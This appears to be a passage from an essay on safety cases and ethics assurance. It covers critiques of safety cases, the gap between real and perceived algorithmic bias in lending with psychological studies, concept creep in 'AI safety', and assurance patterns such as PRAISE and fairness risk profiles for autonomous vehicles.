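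One way to spot a blind activity is to ask, before it starts, what result would make someone change the system or stop using it. If nobody can think of one, the activity may still be useful for something else, but it can't justify more confidence that the system is safe.

### Safety work and the safety of work

Rae and David Provan consider those other uses in *Safety Work versus the Safety of Work* (2019). By the *safety of work* they mean how well people are protected from harm while an organisation does its ordinary business. *Safety work* is what the organisation does in the name of safety. Managers often take it for granted that the second improves the first. Rae and Provan divide safety work into four categories, which a hospital could illustrate as follows:

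- *Social safety* expresses a shared commitment to safety. A ward manager opens each meeting by reminding staff that patients come first.
- *Demonstrated safety* shows outsiders that the organisation is safe. The hospital prepares a file on its pumps for an inspector.
- *Administrative safety* consists of making and following the organisation's own rules. Nurses complete a form each time they set a pump.
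- *Physical safety* changes the equipment or surroundings. A technician fits a valve that stops the drug from flowing too fast.

Only physical safety protects patients directly. The other three can protect them only by influencing what people do, and organisations may keep doing them for reasons that have little to do with accidents. For example, a hospital that stopped preparing files could lose its licence even if its patients were just as safe.

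A safety case mainly concerns demonstrated safety, since it is usually written for a regulator or customer. Guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence gives several reasons for having one: courts give written evidence more weight than spoken testimony, written records help an organisation whose staff change jobs often, and engineers can reuse the information for similar systems. These reasons are sensible, but a ministry could obtain most of the benefits without making any equipment safer. Better records might prevent an accident by alerting a new engineer to an old fuel leak, but only if the engineer read them.

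The categories classify safety work by its purpose, which doesn't determine its effects. Someone preparing the hospital's inspection file might notice that the pump has no valve, and a reminder at a meeting might prompt a nurse to report a sticking button. To find out whether demonstrated safety leads to physical safety, researchers have to track what happens after the file is prepared or the meeting ends.

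### The charge of confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is probably the best-known critic of safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that they encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion and overlook evidence against it. For example, a team asked to show that a pump is safe will naturally collect successful tests, and may miss hazards it would have found if asked how the pump could kill someone.

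Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, identifies two more problems that both Leveson and Haddon-Cave raise. Organisations often write the safety case after they have finished designing the system, and they often treat it as a paperwork exercise. Each problem makes confirmation bias worse. An engineer who finds a hazard after a factory has started making the pump may have to recommend an expensive redesign, and so is under pressure to explain the hazard away. Tim Kelly, who developed much of the method for writing safety cases, called the result an "apologetic safety case", in which the organisation admits that something doesn't work as intended but argues that it is acceptable anyway.

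Diagrams can add to the problem. Many engineers draw their safety cases as tree diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Haddon-Cave has seen GSN diagrams yards long. He warns that people find complexity comforting, and that a diagram with "the system is safe" in its top box can become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, three engineers at the University of York, where researchers developed GSN, reply to the critics. They dismiss some objections, such as the claim that engineers only ever write safety cases at the end of a project. But they consider the risk of confirmation bias credible, and they admit that hardly anyone has studied whether safety cases are worth their cost. Since the same is true of most safety activities, they think the useful question is whether regulation based on safety cases works better than the alternatives, and if so,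 where, when and how.

Safety cases need to be compared with the alternatives because an organisation that does without them will spend the money on something else. It could follow a detailed standard that specifies which tests and checks engineers must carry out, as Wassyng and colleagues have proposed. These engineers could be biased too, since a team that expects a test to succeed may choose easy inputs. But a standard written by outsiders can at least require some tests that the team would rather avoid. However, it can cover only the hazards its writers thought of, which is a serious weakness for a new kind of system.

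The York reply is fair, but it doesn't show that safety cases work. If nobody knows whether they work better than the alternatives, neither their supporters nor their critics can assume the answer. Habli and colleagues accept this and warn that the field risks a "crisis of legitimacy" without better evidence.

### What the studies measured

Habli and colleagues consider a NASA report by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (2017), the main work on whether safety cases are effective. Rinehart and colleagues reviewed the literature, interviewed practitioners and identified seven claims that people make for assurance cases. These include claims that assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, organise information better, make responsibilities clearer and offer an efficient route to certification. None of the seven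 is a direct claim that fewer people get hurt. The report also can't confirm the claims, because the literature contained very little systematic evidence and the people interviewed were describing their own work.

Success stories from big projects are also weak evidence that assurance work makes systems safer. Habli and colleagues call them "little more than detailed anecdotes" and point out that the projects differ too much to compare.

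*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* used a more systematic method, but on a very small scale. Nine of the 45 people invited agreed to take part: two software developers, two safety analysts, two assessors from a US federal agency and three researchers. The researchers running the study interviewed each participant for 45 to 60 minutes, then sent them a survey asking them to rate the importance of each benefit from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (extremely important).

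| Perceived benefit | Interviewees who mentioned it | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Helps developers and assessors communicate | 7 of 9 | 3.86 |
| Helps the team think about safety | 3 of 9 | 3.86 |
| Fills the gap when no regulations exist for a new system | 2 of 9 | 3.71 |
| Is easy to engage with | 4 of 9 | 3.14 |

These averages are possible if seven people answered each question but not if nine did, so the survey probably had even fewer participants than the interviews.

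The second row matters most for whether assurance makes systems safer. One analyst explained that writing down an argument makes engineers notice their assumptions and ask whether they have evidence for them, which could plausibly expose a fault. *Ethical Assurance* (Burr and Leslie, 2021) similarly argues that outside scrutiny can expose gaps in the evidence and let developers fix them. But the interview study didn't record how many faults the interviewees had found by writing down arguments, or what they did about them. It also sampled people who already worked with safety cases. Some of them shared Leveson's worry, saying that manufacturers could overlook or omit hazards because they write their own arguments.

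Nobody seems to have run a controlled trial to test whether safety cases reduce accidents. Habli and colleagues list the lack of controlled studies among the obstacles to judging safety cases, and conclude that the evidence for their value is weak. Claims about their effect on accidents, whether favourable or unfavourable, therefore rest mainly on individual examples and plausible reasoning. The weak evidence doesn't show that safety cases are useless, since the evidence for the alternatives is often just as poor.

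### Why a trial would be so difficult

A trial would have to count very rare events. Suppose that, without a safety case, a type of aircraft has one serious accident caused by its design every 100 years, and that a good safety case would halve this rate. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need to observe about 65 such accidents, which would mean following around 870 types of aircraft for ten years, half of them with safety cases. A smaller effect would require an even larger trial.

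Researchers can't tell whether safety cases make systems safer just by comparing existing systems. Careful companies may be more likely to write good safety cases, but they would probably have fewer accidents anyway. Regulators may also demand safety cases for the most dangerous systems, which would make safety cases look harmful. In principle, researchers could remove both distortions by choosing at random which teams write a safety case. Habli and colleagues doubt that managers would pay for this, because assuring a system is already expensive and a fair comparison would require doing it twice. Companies also keep many of their safety cases confidential.

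A more practical approach is to study how a safety case is supposed to prevent accidents. Habli and colleagues sketch a study of aircraft software that would compare a safety case in GSN, a detailed log of hazards, and the records that DO-178C requires. Researchers would use surveys, interviews and observation to see which of these helped engineers understand and control the ways software failures contribute to hazards. They would then review reports of safety events caused by the software over five years of operation.

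Habli and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that the effect of assurance work on safety depends on the system. Making the assurance argument more rigorous might achieve very little for conventional wheel-braking software, which engineers understand well, but it might reduce accidents for software that steers an unmanned aircraft along a taxiway. They also hypothesize that too much formality could do harm by making the argument harder for different specialists to discuss.

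Such studies could also show where the process fails. For example, the people who write a safety case might often find contradictions in a design, but persuade the designers to change it only if the designers respect them. Researchers could learn this by watching a few projects closely, without waiting for accidents. Counting the design changes that followed from each safety case would be a good start, though some changes would matter far more than others.

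### Looking for reasons why a pump is unsafe

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he calls "invaluable" when people use them properly. He recommended that the armed forces write them in-house, keep them short, and involve the people who use the equipment. He also wanted to call them "risk cases", to make clear that their purpose is to manage risk and not to assume safety. The new name doesn't seem to have caught on, as the UK government's *MASSC Issue 3*, a manual for military aircraft, still refers to safety cases. The manual does include a chapter on common pitfalls, with the Nimrod as an example.

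Hawkins tries to build the search for danger into the method. Engineers develop the argument one level at a time, and at each level they must look for reasons it might be wrong before they continue. A *rebuttal* is evidence that a claim is false, such as a record of a failure the team had called impossible. An *undercutting* challenge gives a reason to doubt that the argument supports the claim, though the claim may still be true.

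Hawkins illustrates the method with an infusion pump that delivers insulin. The team starts with the claim that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, which it treats as something to investigate. It lists three hazards, namely blood sugar that is too low, blood sugar that is too high, and infection, and proposes to argue that each risk is as low as reasonably practicable. It then looks for challenges and decides how to respond to each:

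| Challenge | Response |
|---|---|
| The design document may not match the pumps that leave the factory | Show that qualified people wrote and reviewed the document |
| Users may modify the pump | Cite tests showing that it is tamper-proof |
| People may not use the pump as the guide describes | Train users, and audit how they use it |
| The list of hazards may be incomplete | Justify how the team looked for hazards, and set up a way for users to report new ones |
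| Experience with earlier pumps shows a risk of allergic reactions to the materials | Add allergic reactions to the list, and argue separately that this risk is under control |

The team then makes these changes and repeats the process at the next level. Independent reviewers look for challenges the team missed. After the pump enters service, engineers watch for new evidence against the argument.

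The allergy challenge shows how assurance could lead to ensurance. A team that collected evidence only about its original three hazards might never have considered the pump's materials. But in the example, the team changes only its list of hazards and its argument. To support the new claim, it would have to show that the existing materials are acceptable or replace them. Only replacing them would make the pump itself safer. Training users could also improve safety by preventing injuries, without changing the pump.

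Some of the other responses are less reassuring. The Nimrod's safety case also had an experienced manufacturer, an independent adviser and a formal approval process, so an argument about the qualifications of the people involved might have looked convincing there too. Hawkins relies on engineers to challenge their own work honestly, but they may prefer challenges they can easily answer. He says independent teams still need to validate the method by applying it to more complex systems.

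The Nimrod analysts had already found hazard H73, so a better way of finding hazards would not have been enough. Hawkins's method would have helped if it had made them deal with H73 before continuing. Someone would still have had to refuse to approve the safety case while 40 per cent of its hazards were open.

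## Whether the harm of distrust can be told apart from the wrong itself

The crew of Nimrod XV230 were in danger whatever they believed about the aircraft's safety case. The refused loan applicant, by contrast, was humiliated because she believed the lender's software was biased, although it was fair. No change to the software could have helped her, but a convincing audit might have. Her case seems to show that evidence of safety is part of safety for some hazards.

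The main objection is that the case contains two hazards, the software's bias and applicants' belief that it is biased. They have different causes, since software may be biased because of the records its developers trained it on, while a belief in bias may come from a relative's story or a curt refusal letter. They also have different remedies. Engineers can correct the software while applicants go on distrusting it, and a good explanation can change applicants' minds even if the software stays the same. Menon and colleagues claim that perceived bias can do harm whether or not the bias exists, but even this claim makes sense only if the bias and the perception of it are separate.

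For each hazard, then, there can be ensurance without assurance. A lender's software can be fair even if the lender has no evidence that it is. Applicants may also trust the lender without it having evidence that they do, perhaps because its letters are very clear but it has never asked anyone about them. The lender would need an audit to find out whether the software is fair, and a survey to find out whether applicants trust it.

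The harm of distrust is easy to confuse with the wrong itself because one document can address both. A published audit gives people reason to believe that the software is fair, which is assurance against bias. If the audit also stops applicants from worrying, it is ensurance against distress.

Each hazard can also make the other worse. People whose families were turned away by banks for decades have good reason to distrust the next lender. If they stop applying, the lender collects fewer records of how they repay, and later versions of its software may judge them less accurately. A lender that treats distrust only as a public relations problem could therefore miss a cause of real unfairness. But engineers analyse hazards separately even though they often affect each other, as when a flood starts an electrical fire.

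### Three applicants

Three invented cases show how far the harm of believing in bias can diverge from the wrong of being biased.

Ruth, the original applicant, is harmed by her unfounded belief that the software is biased, even though it treated her fairly. The lender may have wronged her separately by giving no reason for its decision. If it had explained the decision fully and honestly and she still hadn't believed it, she would have suffered the same distress without the lender wronging her. Good evidence might spare her further distress, but it couldn't make the decision fairer.

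Nadia applies to a lender whose software really does mark down her group. The lender refuses her a £10,000 loan over five years at 8 per cent, so she borrows the money elsewhere at 12 per cent. She assumes her finances were the reason and isn't upset. She still pays about £1,180 more in interest, and the lender has wronged her and everyone else its software marked down. Evidence of the bias would probably upset her, but it would also let her complain and give the lender a reason to correct the software.

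The lender's staff may not know about the bias either. Emmer, Dorn and Mata (2024) note in *The Immediate Effect of Discrimination on Mental Health* that people who carry out an institution's discriminatory policies often don't perceive the discrimination, because the policies may predate their involvement. Such policies can damage health by limiting access to good education and jobs, even if the victims don't notice the discrimination.

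Joan applies to the same lender as Nadia, after the lender has published an audit in which the auditors wrongly called its software fair. She reads the audit, accepts her refusal and pays the same extra interest. If the lender knew that the audit was false, it has deceived her as well as discriminated against her. If the auditors made an honest mistake, nobody has lied, but she is no better off. The audit also makes the discrimination likely to last longer, because without it she might have asked for a review. Accurate evidence would expose both the bias and the bad audit.

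Ranking these cases by distress alone would put them in the wrong order, because Ruth is the only applicant who is upset and the only one the software treated fairly. Reducing distress is worthwhile, but a lender can't use distress to measure fairness.

### What believing in discrimination does to people

Ruth's distress is realistic. Psychologists have studied for decades how perceived discrimination relates to health, though mostly in daily life rather than with software.

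Pascoe and Smart Richman (2009), in *Perceived Discrimination and Health*, combined the results of 134 articles. People who reported more discrimination tended to have worse mental health, with an average correlation of −0.20. (A correlation of 0 would mean no such tendency, and −1 a perfect one.) Correcting for studies that were probably missing from the sample weakened the correlation to −0.16. For physical health it was −0.13. Schmitt and colleagues (2014), in *The consequences of perceived discrimination for psychological well-being*, found a correlation of −0.23 in data on 144,246 people. A correlation of −0.20 means that differences in perceived discrimination account, statistically, for about 4 per cent of the differences in mental health. A relationship this modest is of little use for predicting any one person's mental health, but it could matter a good deal across a population.

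Correlations can't show that the perception does the damage. In most of the studies, people reported whether they had experienced discrimination, and nobody checked their answers. Pascoe and Smart Richman reply that the experience is stressful whether or not anyone verifies it. That is reasonable, but many of the reports were presumably accurate, and losing a job to discrimination can damage someone's health whatever they believe the reason was. The data therefore mix people like Ruth with people who have correctly noticed discrimination.

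People like Nadia are hard to find in the data. Pascoe and Smart Richman excluded studies in which the researchers rather than the participants judged whether discrimination had occurred. Someone in her position would count as having experienced little discrimination, so these correlations can't measure the total harm of discrimination.

Poor mental health might also make people more likely to perceive discrimination, but this probably isn't the whole explanation. Schmitt and colleagues still found a correlation of −0.15 in studies that followed people over time and allowed for their earlier well-being. Pascoe and Smart Richman cite a study in which reports of discrimination predicted mental health seven to nine years later, after allowing for earlier emotional health.

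Experiments provide better evidence about causes because researchers can decide at random who encounters discrimination, so the groups should, on average, have had similar past experiences of it. Emmer and colleagues combined 73 such studies with 12,097 participants. Discrimination worsened mental health by 0.30 standard deviations, so the average participant exposed to it did worse than about 62 per cent of the comparison group. The effect was larger (0.55) when the experiment made discrimination seem pervasive than when it involved a single event (0.25). Most participants were young, well-educated women, and the experiments measured only immediate effects.

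An earlier set of experiments, reviewed in the 2014 article, complicates Ruth's case. Giving people a general impression of discrimination lowered their well-being by 0.25 standard deviations. But when people had a particular setback, blaming it on discrimination made them feel no worse, on average, than blaming it on themselves. Ruth would have had the setback either way, since the lender would have refused anyone with her debts. Believing she was refused because of her group may therefore have hurt her no more than believing she was refused because she was a bad risk. Concluding that every lender rejects people like her could be much worse. The later review did find harm from single events, but it covered a wider range of experiments, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

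The perception argument is therefore right that perceived discrimination can harm people. But the experiments can show this only because researchers can change what people perceive without changing their history of real discrimination, which is what we would expect if the two-hazards objection is right.

### How well people notice unfairness

If people's judgements of fairness were accurate, a lender could skip the audit and count complaints. Experiments suggest that this would work badly.

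Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, recruited workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. They described an algorithm that would supposedly decide who earned a "Master" qualification, which gives access to better-paid work. Some participants saw a table showing that the algorithm made errors about equally often for every group. Others saw one showing that it made errors for 10.7 per cent of women and 2.6 per cent of men, with similar gaps by age and race. The researchers then told each participant that they had passed or failed, but chose the result at random.

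The 579 participants whose answers counted rated the algorithm's fairness on a seven-point scale. Bias lowered the rating by 0.40 points, while being failed by the algorithm lowered it by 1.03. On these figures, people would rate a biased algorithm that passed them about 0.6 points higher than an unbiased one that failed them. They noticed bias when they saw a table of it, but their own result mattered more. A lender could therefore improve its reputation for fairness by approving more loans, even if it treated groups as unequally as before.

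Openness didn't reliably help either. Some participants read that the organisation published details of its algorithm, and others that it published nothing. Publishing the details made no significant difference overall, but participants judged a biased algorithm about half a point more harshly if the organisation was open about how it worked. This gives an organisation with a biased system a reason to keep the details secret.

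Explanations can be reassuring without being informative. In a 2019 experiment with a food recommendation system, Eiband and colleagues compared real explanations with "placebic" ones, which look like explanations but contain no useful information. Participants reported similar levels of trust in both. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), participants received differing amounts of explanation for an unfair model that predicted who would pass the bar exam. They were most likely to call the model fair in the two conditions with the most explanation. Among those who received everything, 89 per cent of errors came from following the model when it was wrong, compared with 75 per cent in the other conditions. These participants were in much the same position as Joan, although the information that reassured them didn't have to be false.

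The problem may be that people receive information without understanding it. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) tested charts that explain biased models and found that people who understood a biased model better tended to trust it less, as they should. A lender could therefore reassure applicants about a biased system by giving them explanations they couldn't follow.

The right explanations can also make decisions fairer. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) studied people making parole decisions with an AI system's help. When they also received explanations about fairness, most of the statistical tests showed a significant reduction in bias. Three did not, including two of the three race and sex tests of how often a positive prediction is correct. The experiment also couldn't establish that the explanations reduced automation bias, the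 tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. The results are encouraging evidence about how decision-makers use explanations, but they are little evidence about whether the people being judged would feel fairly treated.

Judgements of fairness also depend on what people think caused a difference between groups. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people about software that predicts cancer in two racial groups. In one question, a model trained only on Race A was 88 per cent accurate, and a model trained only on Race B was 78 per cent accurate. Participants rated three possible final systems:

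- one that was 88 per cent accurate for both groups;
- one that was 83 per cent accurate for both groups;
- one that kept the original figures of 88 and 78 per cent.

When participants had no information about such differences, or when the groups' figures were the same, they preferred equal accuracy. When the figures differed, they tended to think it fairer to keep the gap, especially if they thought cancer was harder to predict in one group. They were less tolerant of a gap that came from poor data collection. This is surprising because the first system would serve Race B better than the third and Race A equally well. The participants came mainly from computer science mailing lists, graduate housing and online groups for data scientists, so other people might answer differently.

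Most of these studies used hypothetical decisions, so nobody's loan or liberty depended on the result. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) reports the criticism that relying only on hypothetical scenarios can overlook important social and technical complications. Real applicants may look harder for signs of bias, or may care even more about whether they get the money. Still, a lender has little reason to assume that satisfied applicants have been treated fairly.

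### Fear of radiation

Physical hazards can also harm people through their beliefs. The 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident killed workers and firefighters, and caused many cases of thyroid cancer among people who were children at the time. But the Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies and governments, concluded in 2005 that the accident's largest public health problem was its effect on mental health. Many of the people affected had received low doses of radiation. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, the UN's scientific committee on radiation expected no discernible rise in radiation-related illness among the public, and considered the effects on mental and social well-being more important.

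The distress had several causes. Many people had to leave their homes, and those near Fukushima had also lived through an earthquake and a tsunami. But some of the distress came from fear of radiation, including among people whose low exposure was unlikely to make them ill. They resemble Ruth, because the fear harmed them although the radiation had done them little or no physical damage.

A doctor who tells a patient that her radiation dose was low may relieve her fear, but doesn't change the dose. The perception argument therefore can't show that ethical hazards are special. If harm caused by belief made fairness inseparable from evidence of fairness, it would also make radiation safety inseparable from evidence of it.

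Researchers can measure bias without asking applicants whether they feel humiliated, just as they can measure the dose without asking people whether they are afraid. They do this by comparing the decisions on applicants who are equally likely to repay.

In practice, though, a worried resident can buy a dosimeter and measure the radiation in her own kitchen. Ruth has no similar test, because a single refusal is consistent with both fair and biased software. She has to rely on evidence from the lender or an auditor, so missing evidence may leave her more helpless than the resident.

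### How far "safety" should stretch

Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, say that safety engineering has traditionally counted severe psychological injury, such as trauma, as harm, alongside death, burns and broken bones. They argue that people who discuss AI now use "safety" much more broadly.

Their argument uses the idea of concept creep from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who observed that concepts related to harm tend to expand over time. *Vertical* creep extends a concept to milder cases, and *horizontal* creep extends it to new kinds of case. In the 1970s, for example, "bullying" meant intentional, repeated aggression by children against less powerful children. It crept vertically when people began to apply it to unintentional or one-off acts, and horizontally when they began to apply it to adults at work and to behaviour online.

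Fearnley and Habli find both kinds of creep in "AI safety". The term has crept vertically to include effects on mood and emotional well-being, such as anxiety caused by social media. It has crept horizontally to include systemic injustice, such as biased loan decisions, and the risk that a future AI could destroy humanity. They attribute the change partly to the technology, since AI systems can do new kinds of harm and spread old kinds more widely. But banks discriminated against borrowers long before they had software, so in that case people have also started to call a familiar injustice a safety problem.

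Fearnley and Habli don't say whether the expansion is good or bad overall. One benefit they describe is that people who manage risks may consider a fuller range of harms and notice how these interact. Another is that writers of safety cases have to say which harms they mean. The drawbacks include quarrels within the field and the danger that a word covering everything stops being useful. They quote the philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained that an international declaration had stretched safety to "Pretty much all values under the sun".

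Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue for the wider use of "safety". They ask which concept of AI safety would be best, and defend the simple view that research belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm caused by AI systems. They regret the tendency to focus on future catastrophes and the increasingly popular idea that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering. Fearnley, Cairns, Stoneham and colleagues (2025), in *Risk of What?*, report that governments and researchers increasingly consider reducing physical harm necessary but not sufficient for safety. The wider use is attractive in practice because a team that has to show its system is safe would then have to look for bias.

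Others want to keep the projects separate. Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky wants one name for preventing that and another for the project to "have AIs used by banks make fair loans". The two projects do need different experts and tests, but hospitals use the word "safety" for preventing both fires and overdoses, which also need different experts and tests.

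Calling bias a safety problem doesn't make safety depend on evidence. But if "safe" also means that users feel at ease, a system can't be completely safe while they distrust it, and evidence that reassures them makes it safer by definition. A lender that gave its software a single safety score, half for fairness and half for applicants' confidence, could then raise the score by publishing Joan's misleading audit, without making any decision fairer. A wide meaning of "safety" is workable if people report each hazard separately, which Fearnley and Habli hope safety cases will encourage.

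### Which hazards resist the separation

Whether a hazard resists the separation depends on what it would take to remove it.

| Hazard | What would remove it | Could it be absent if the people affected had no evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Biased decisions | Treating equally creditworthy people alike | Yes |
| Invasion of privacy | Not collecting or sharing private information | Yes |
| Distress at supposed bias | People not believing that they face bias | Yes, if they trust the lender anyway |
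| Deception | Not misleading people about the system | Yes, if they never form a false belief |
| Lack of transparency | People being able to find out how the system works | No |
| Lack of accountability | The lender explaining its decisions in a way that others can check | No |
| Lack of informed consent | People understanding what they are agreeing to | No, but they needn't have evidence that the system is fair |

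Distress and deception don't belong with the last three, though they may seem to because they depend on what people believe. People can believe things without evidence, so evidence is only a means of preventing these harms, even if an honest lender has no other means.

Transparency, accountability and informed consent are hard to separate in this way, as the argument from evidence implies. But providing one of these goods is still different from proving that one provides it. A lender might give every applicant a clear explanation that she could check, even if no regulator had ever confirmed that it did so. The applicants would then have transparency without the regulator having any assurance of it.

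Loss of dignity can be something done to a person or something the person feels. A care robot could send pictures of a patient undressing to people who laugh at them, and she would have suffered an indignity even if she never found out. Another patient might feel humiliated because he knows a robot helped him wash, even though it did so gently and in private. A hospital would have to deal with both, and evidence that the robot never shared any pictures would do nothing for the second patient.

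## What an ethics assurance case can and cannot supply

A lender can't give its applicants transparency, accountability or informed consent without giving them evidence, so in these cases producing evidence is part of the remedy. Several groups of researchers have proposed that developers provide this evidence through an ethics assurance case. It uses the same tree of claims, argument and evidence as a safety case, but its top claim is ethical, such as that the software treats people fairly or that using it is acceptable overall.

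### A decision nobody could reasonably reject

The most detailed template is PRAISE, short for "principles-based ethics assurance". Porter, Habli, McDermid and Kaas present it in *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* as a reusable outline that a team fills in for its own system. The top claim is that using the system for a stated purpose in a stated context will be ethically acceptable. Porter and colleagues define "ethically acceptable" to mean that the people affected "could not reasonably reject" the decision to deploy the system.

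The definition comes from the social contract tradition in philosophy, and it isn't a prediction that nobody will object. People sometimes object unreasonably or accept what they have good reason to reject. Joan accepted a biased refusal because a mistaken audit had reassured her, but she could reasonably have rejected the lender's software.

Four principles from medical ethics support the top claim:

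- *Beneficence*: the system benefits the people it affects.
- *Non-maleficence*: it doesn't cause them unjustified harm.
- *Respect for autonomy*: it doesn't deceive or manipulate them, and they can consent to it and stop it if it goes wrong.
- *Justice*: the benefits, the remaining risks and the limits on autonomy fall equitably on different groups.

Justice sits directly below the top claim. The team first works through the other three principles and records in three tables who benefits, who bears risk and whose autonomy the system limits. It then compares the tables to judge whether the overall distribution is equitable.

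Porter and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary driverless taxi service that carries passengers from a city's main railway station to places within a five-mile-wide area. Those affected include passengers, pedestrians, residents, human taxi drivers, the workers who build the taxis, the companies involved and the city council.

One branch of the argument concerns bias against pedestrians. The taxi's software might fail to recognise some people as reliably as others because its developers trained it on images that didn't represent the local population. The team would work down the branch as follows:

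1. It claims that the taxis don't cause unjustified harm to pedestrians, and lists biased recognition among the hazards.
2. It argues that it has correctly identified what kind of hazard this is, how likely it is and how severe it would be. The evidence might include an audit of the training images and separate test results for different groups of pedestrians.
3. It argues that the hazard will stay under control, and supports this with a plan to monitor the taxis for as long as they run.
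4. It enters any remaining risk in the table of risks. Under the justice argument, it then asks whether pedestrians get enough in return.

This is ordinary assurance applied to an ethical hazard, and it would make the taxis fairer only if the team found and corrected a problem.

People can't consent to a system without information about it. PRAISE requires that they have this information and the opportunity to agree to the system or opt out. A passenger can agree or opt out when booking, but nobody can ask every pedestrian who crosses the road. Porter and colleagues think it seems acceptable for trustworthy regulators to consent on pedestrians' behalf. That may be the best available arrangement, but it protects pedestrians without obtaining their consent.

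Transparency has only a supporting role in PRAISE. Porter and colleagues say it matters "just when and because" it helps people put the four main principles into practice. They call for transparency about both how the machine works and the decisions people made while developing it, and ask for information that is sufficient, truthful, relevant and easy to understand. They also point out that too much information can distract from a developer's bad intentions.

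This conflicts with the argument from evidence, on which a refused applicant may be owed an explanation even if it improves nothing else. The practical difference may be small. An applicant can't easily decide what to do next without knowing why the lender refused her, so respect for autonomy would give the lender a reason to tell her. A larger gap is that PRAISE has no principle of responsibility. Porter and colleagues leave that to a separate argument because responsibility is legally complex. A team could therefore complete the pattern without settling who must answer to a pedestrian injured by a taxi.

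### Which kind of fairness a car should follow

Developers often have to choose between designs that are equally safe overall but put different people at risk. *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Menon and Alexander, 2019) describes how to make that choice explicit and carry it through to the finished car. Menon later helped develop EHAZOP, the method for finding ethical hazards.

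The choice arises because several designs can reduce the total risk as low as reasonably practicable. If developers make a car's sensors more sensitive, for example, the car will miss fewer objects but brake more often for objects that aren't there. Menon and Alexander list ten "risk profiles", each of which prioritizes reducing certain risks. Developers might concentrate on the most likely accidents, the most severe ones, or those that injure a particular group, such as children.

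Two of the profiles are different versions of fairness. *Fairness in improvement* means reducing every risk by the same amount. *Fairness in outcome* means bringing all the risks to a similar level, which requires reducing the highest ones first. With invented figures for serious injuries per 100 million miles, the two can favour different cars:

| | Human drivers | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|---|
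| Injuries to people in the car | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Injuries to cyclists | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| Total | 20 | 12 | 12 |

Car A is fair in improvement because both groups suffer four fewer injuries, whereas Car B is fair in outcome because both groups end up with six.

Suppose a developer believes that cars should above all protect vulnerable road users, and so chooses fairness in outcome. Under Menon and Alexander's method, the developer would:

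1. State the ethical position, and justify it against the laws and the social and ethical norms of the place where the car will drive.
2. Choose the risk profile that expresses the position, here fairness in outcome.
3. Turn the profile into safety requirements. One might be that the car detects cyclists at a certain distance, even if it then brakes needlessly more often and injures more of its passengers.
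4. Show with test results that the car meets the requirements.
5. Look for new behaviour that conflicts with the position, for instance after the car's software has learned from experience, and correct it.

The developer must also show that its engineers followed a professional code of conduct throughout.

A good ethics assurance case would show that Car B follows its developer's position. But the makers of Car A could write an equally good case for fairness in improvement, and neither case would show which kind of fairness is right. Menon and Alexander deliberately allow selfish positions too, so that the public can see developers' real motives. A company worried about its reputation might try to reduce accidents of any kind by choosing a steadier driving style, even if the car occasionally misses an object, while one worried about insurance claims for deaths might choose more sensitive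 sensors. Both could carry out their positions faithfully while adjusting the sensors in opposite directions.

The first step rules out some positions. Menon and Alexander assume that developers comply with human rights law, and they expect the justification for a selfish position to be fairly weak, even where the car's behaviour is acceptable. However, Cars A and B would probably both pass this step. Norms can also be unjust. The banks that used to turn away Ruth's group may well have been following the social norms of their time.

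Some goods consist partly in evidence, and the method contributes to them mainly through disclosure. Menon and Alexander hold that developers must tell the public about ethically motivated trade-offs so that people can give informed consent to the risks. A cyclist who learns that her city has approved Car A can't opt out of sharing the road with it, but she can ask the council to approve Car B instead.

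### Who has to be convinced

Burr and Leslie pay more attention to the people who receive an ethics assurance case. Their example is a hypothetical hospital tool that sorts incoming patients by how likely they are to get worse. Its developers start with the goal of fairness. Because "this tool is fair" is too vague to support with evidence, they instead claim that healthcare professionals who use the tool in a formal healthcare setting can help advance health equity, and they define equity.

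Suppose the developers then claim that the tool's outputs are fair because they trained it to satisfy a mathematical definition of fairness, and attach the results. Burr and Leslie point out that the developers must still explain why that definition is appropriate. They might say that a representative group of patients, staff and experts chose it after discussing the alternatives. Safety cases need a similar explanation, but in an ethics case it also requires a moral judgement.

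Burr and Leslie count something as evidence only if the recipient judges that it supports the conclusion. They therefore want the case to be part of a continuing conversation in which people outside the project can check the claims and challenge the goals. A recipient who already trusts the developers may ask for less documentation. That saves time between colleagues, but it would be a poor rule for loan applicants, since the audit Joan trusted was wrong.

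*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) combines ethics and safety in one structure. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". An ethical argument based on PRAISE sits above arguments about the safety of the whole system and about the AI model inside it, so a reader can trace an ethical claim down to a particular dataset or test. In this structure, safety is one value among several, and developers must justify any gain in safety that compromises another value.

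One example is a robot that helps people with limited mobility dress at home. It has to monitor its user, who may be partly undressed. Closer monitoring might prevent an injury but would intrude more on the user's privacy. A team that wrote only a safety case could add the monitoring without considering privacy, but the BIG argument would require it to discuss both the safety benefit and the loss of privacy.

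The four methods differ in what a team must show and to whom:

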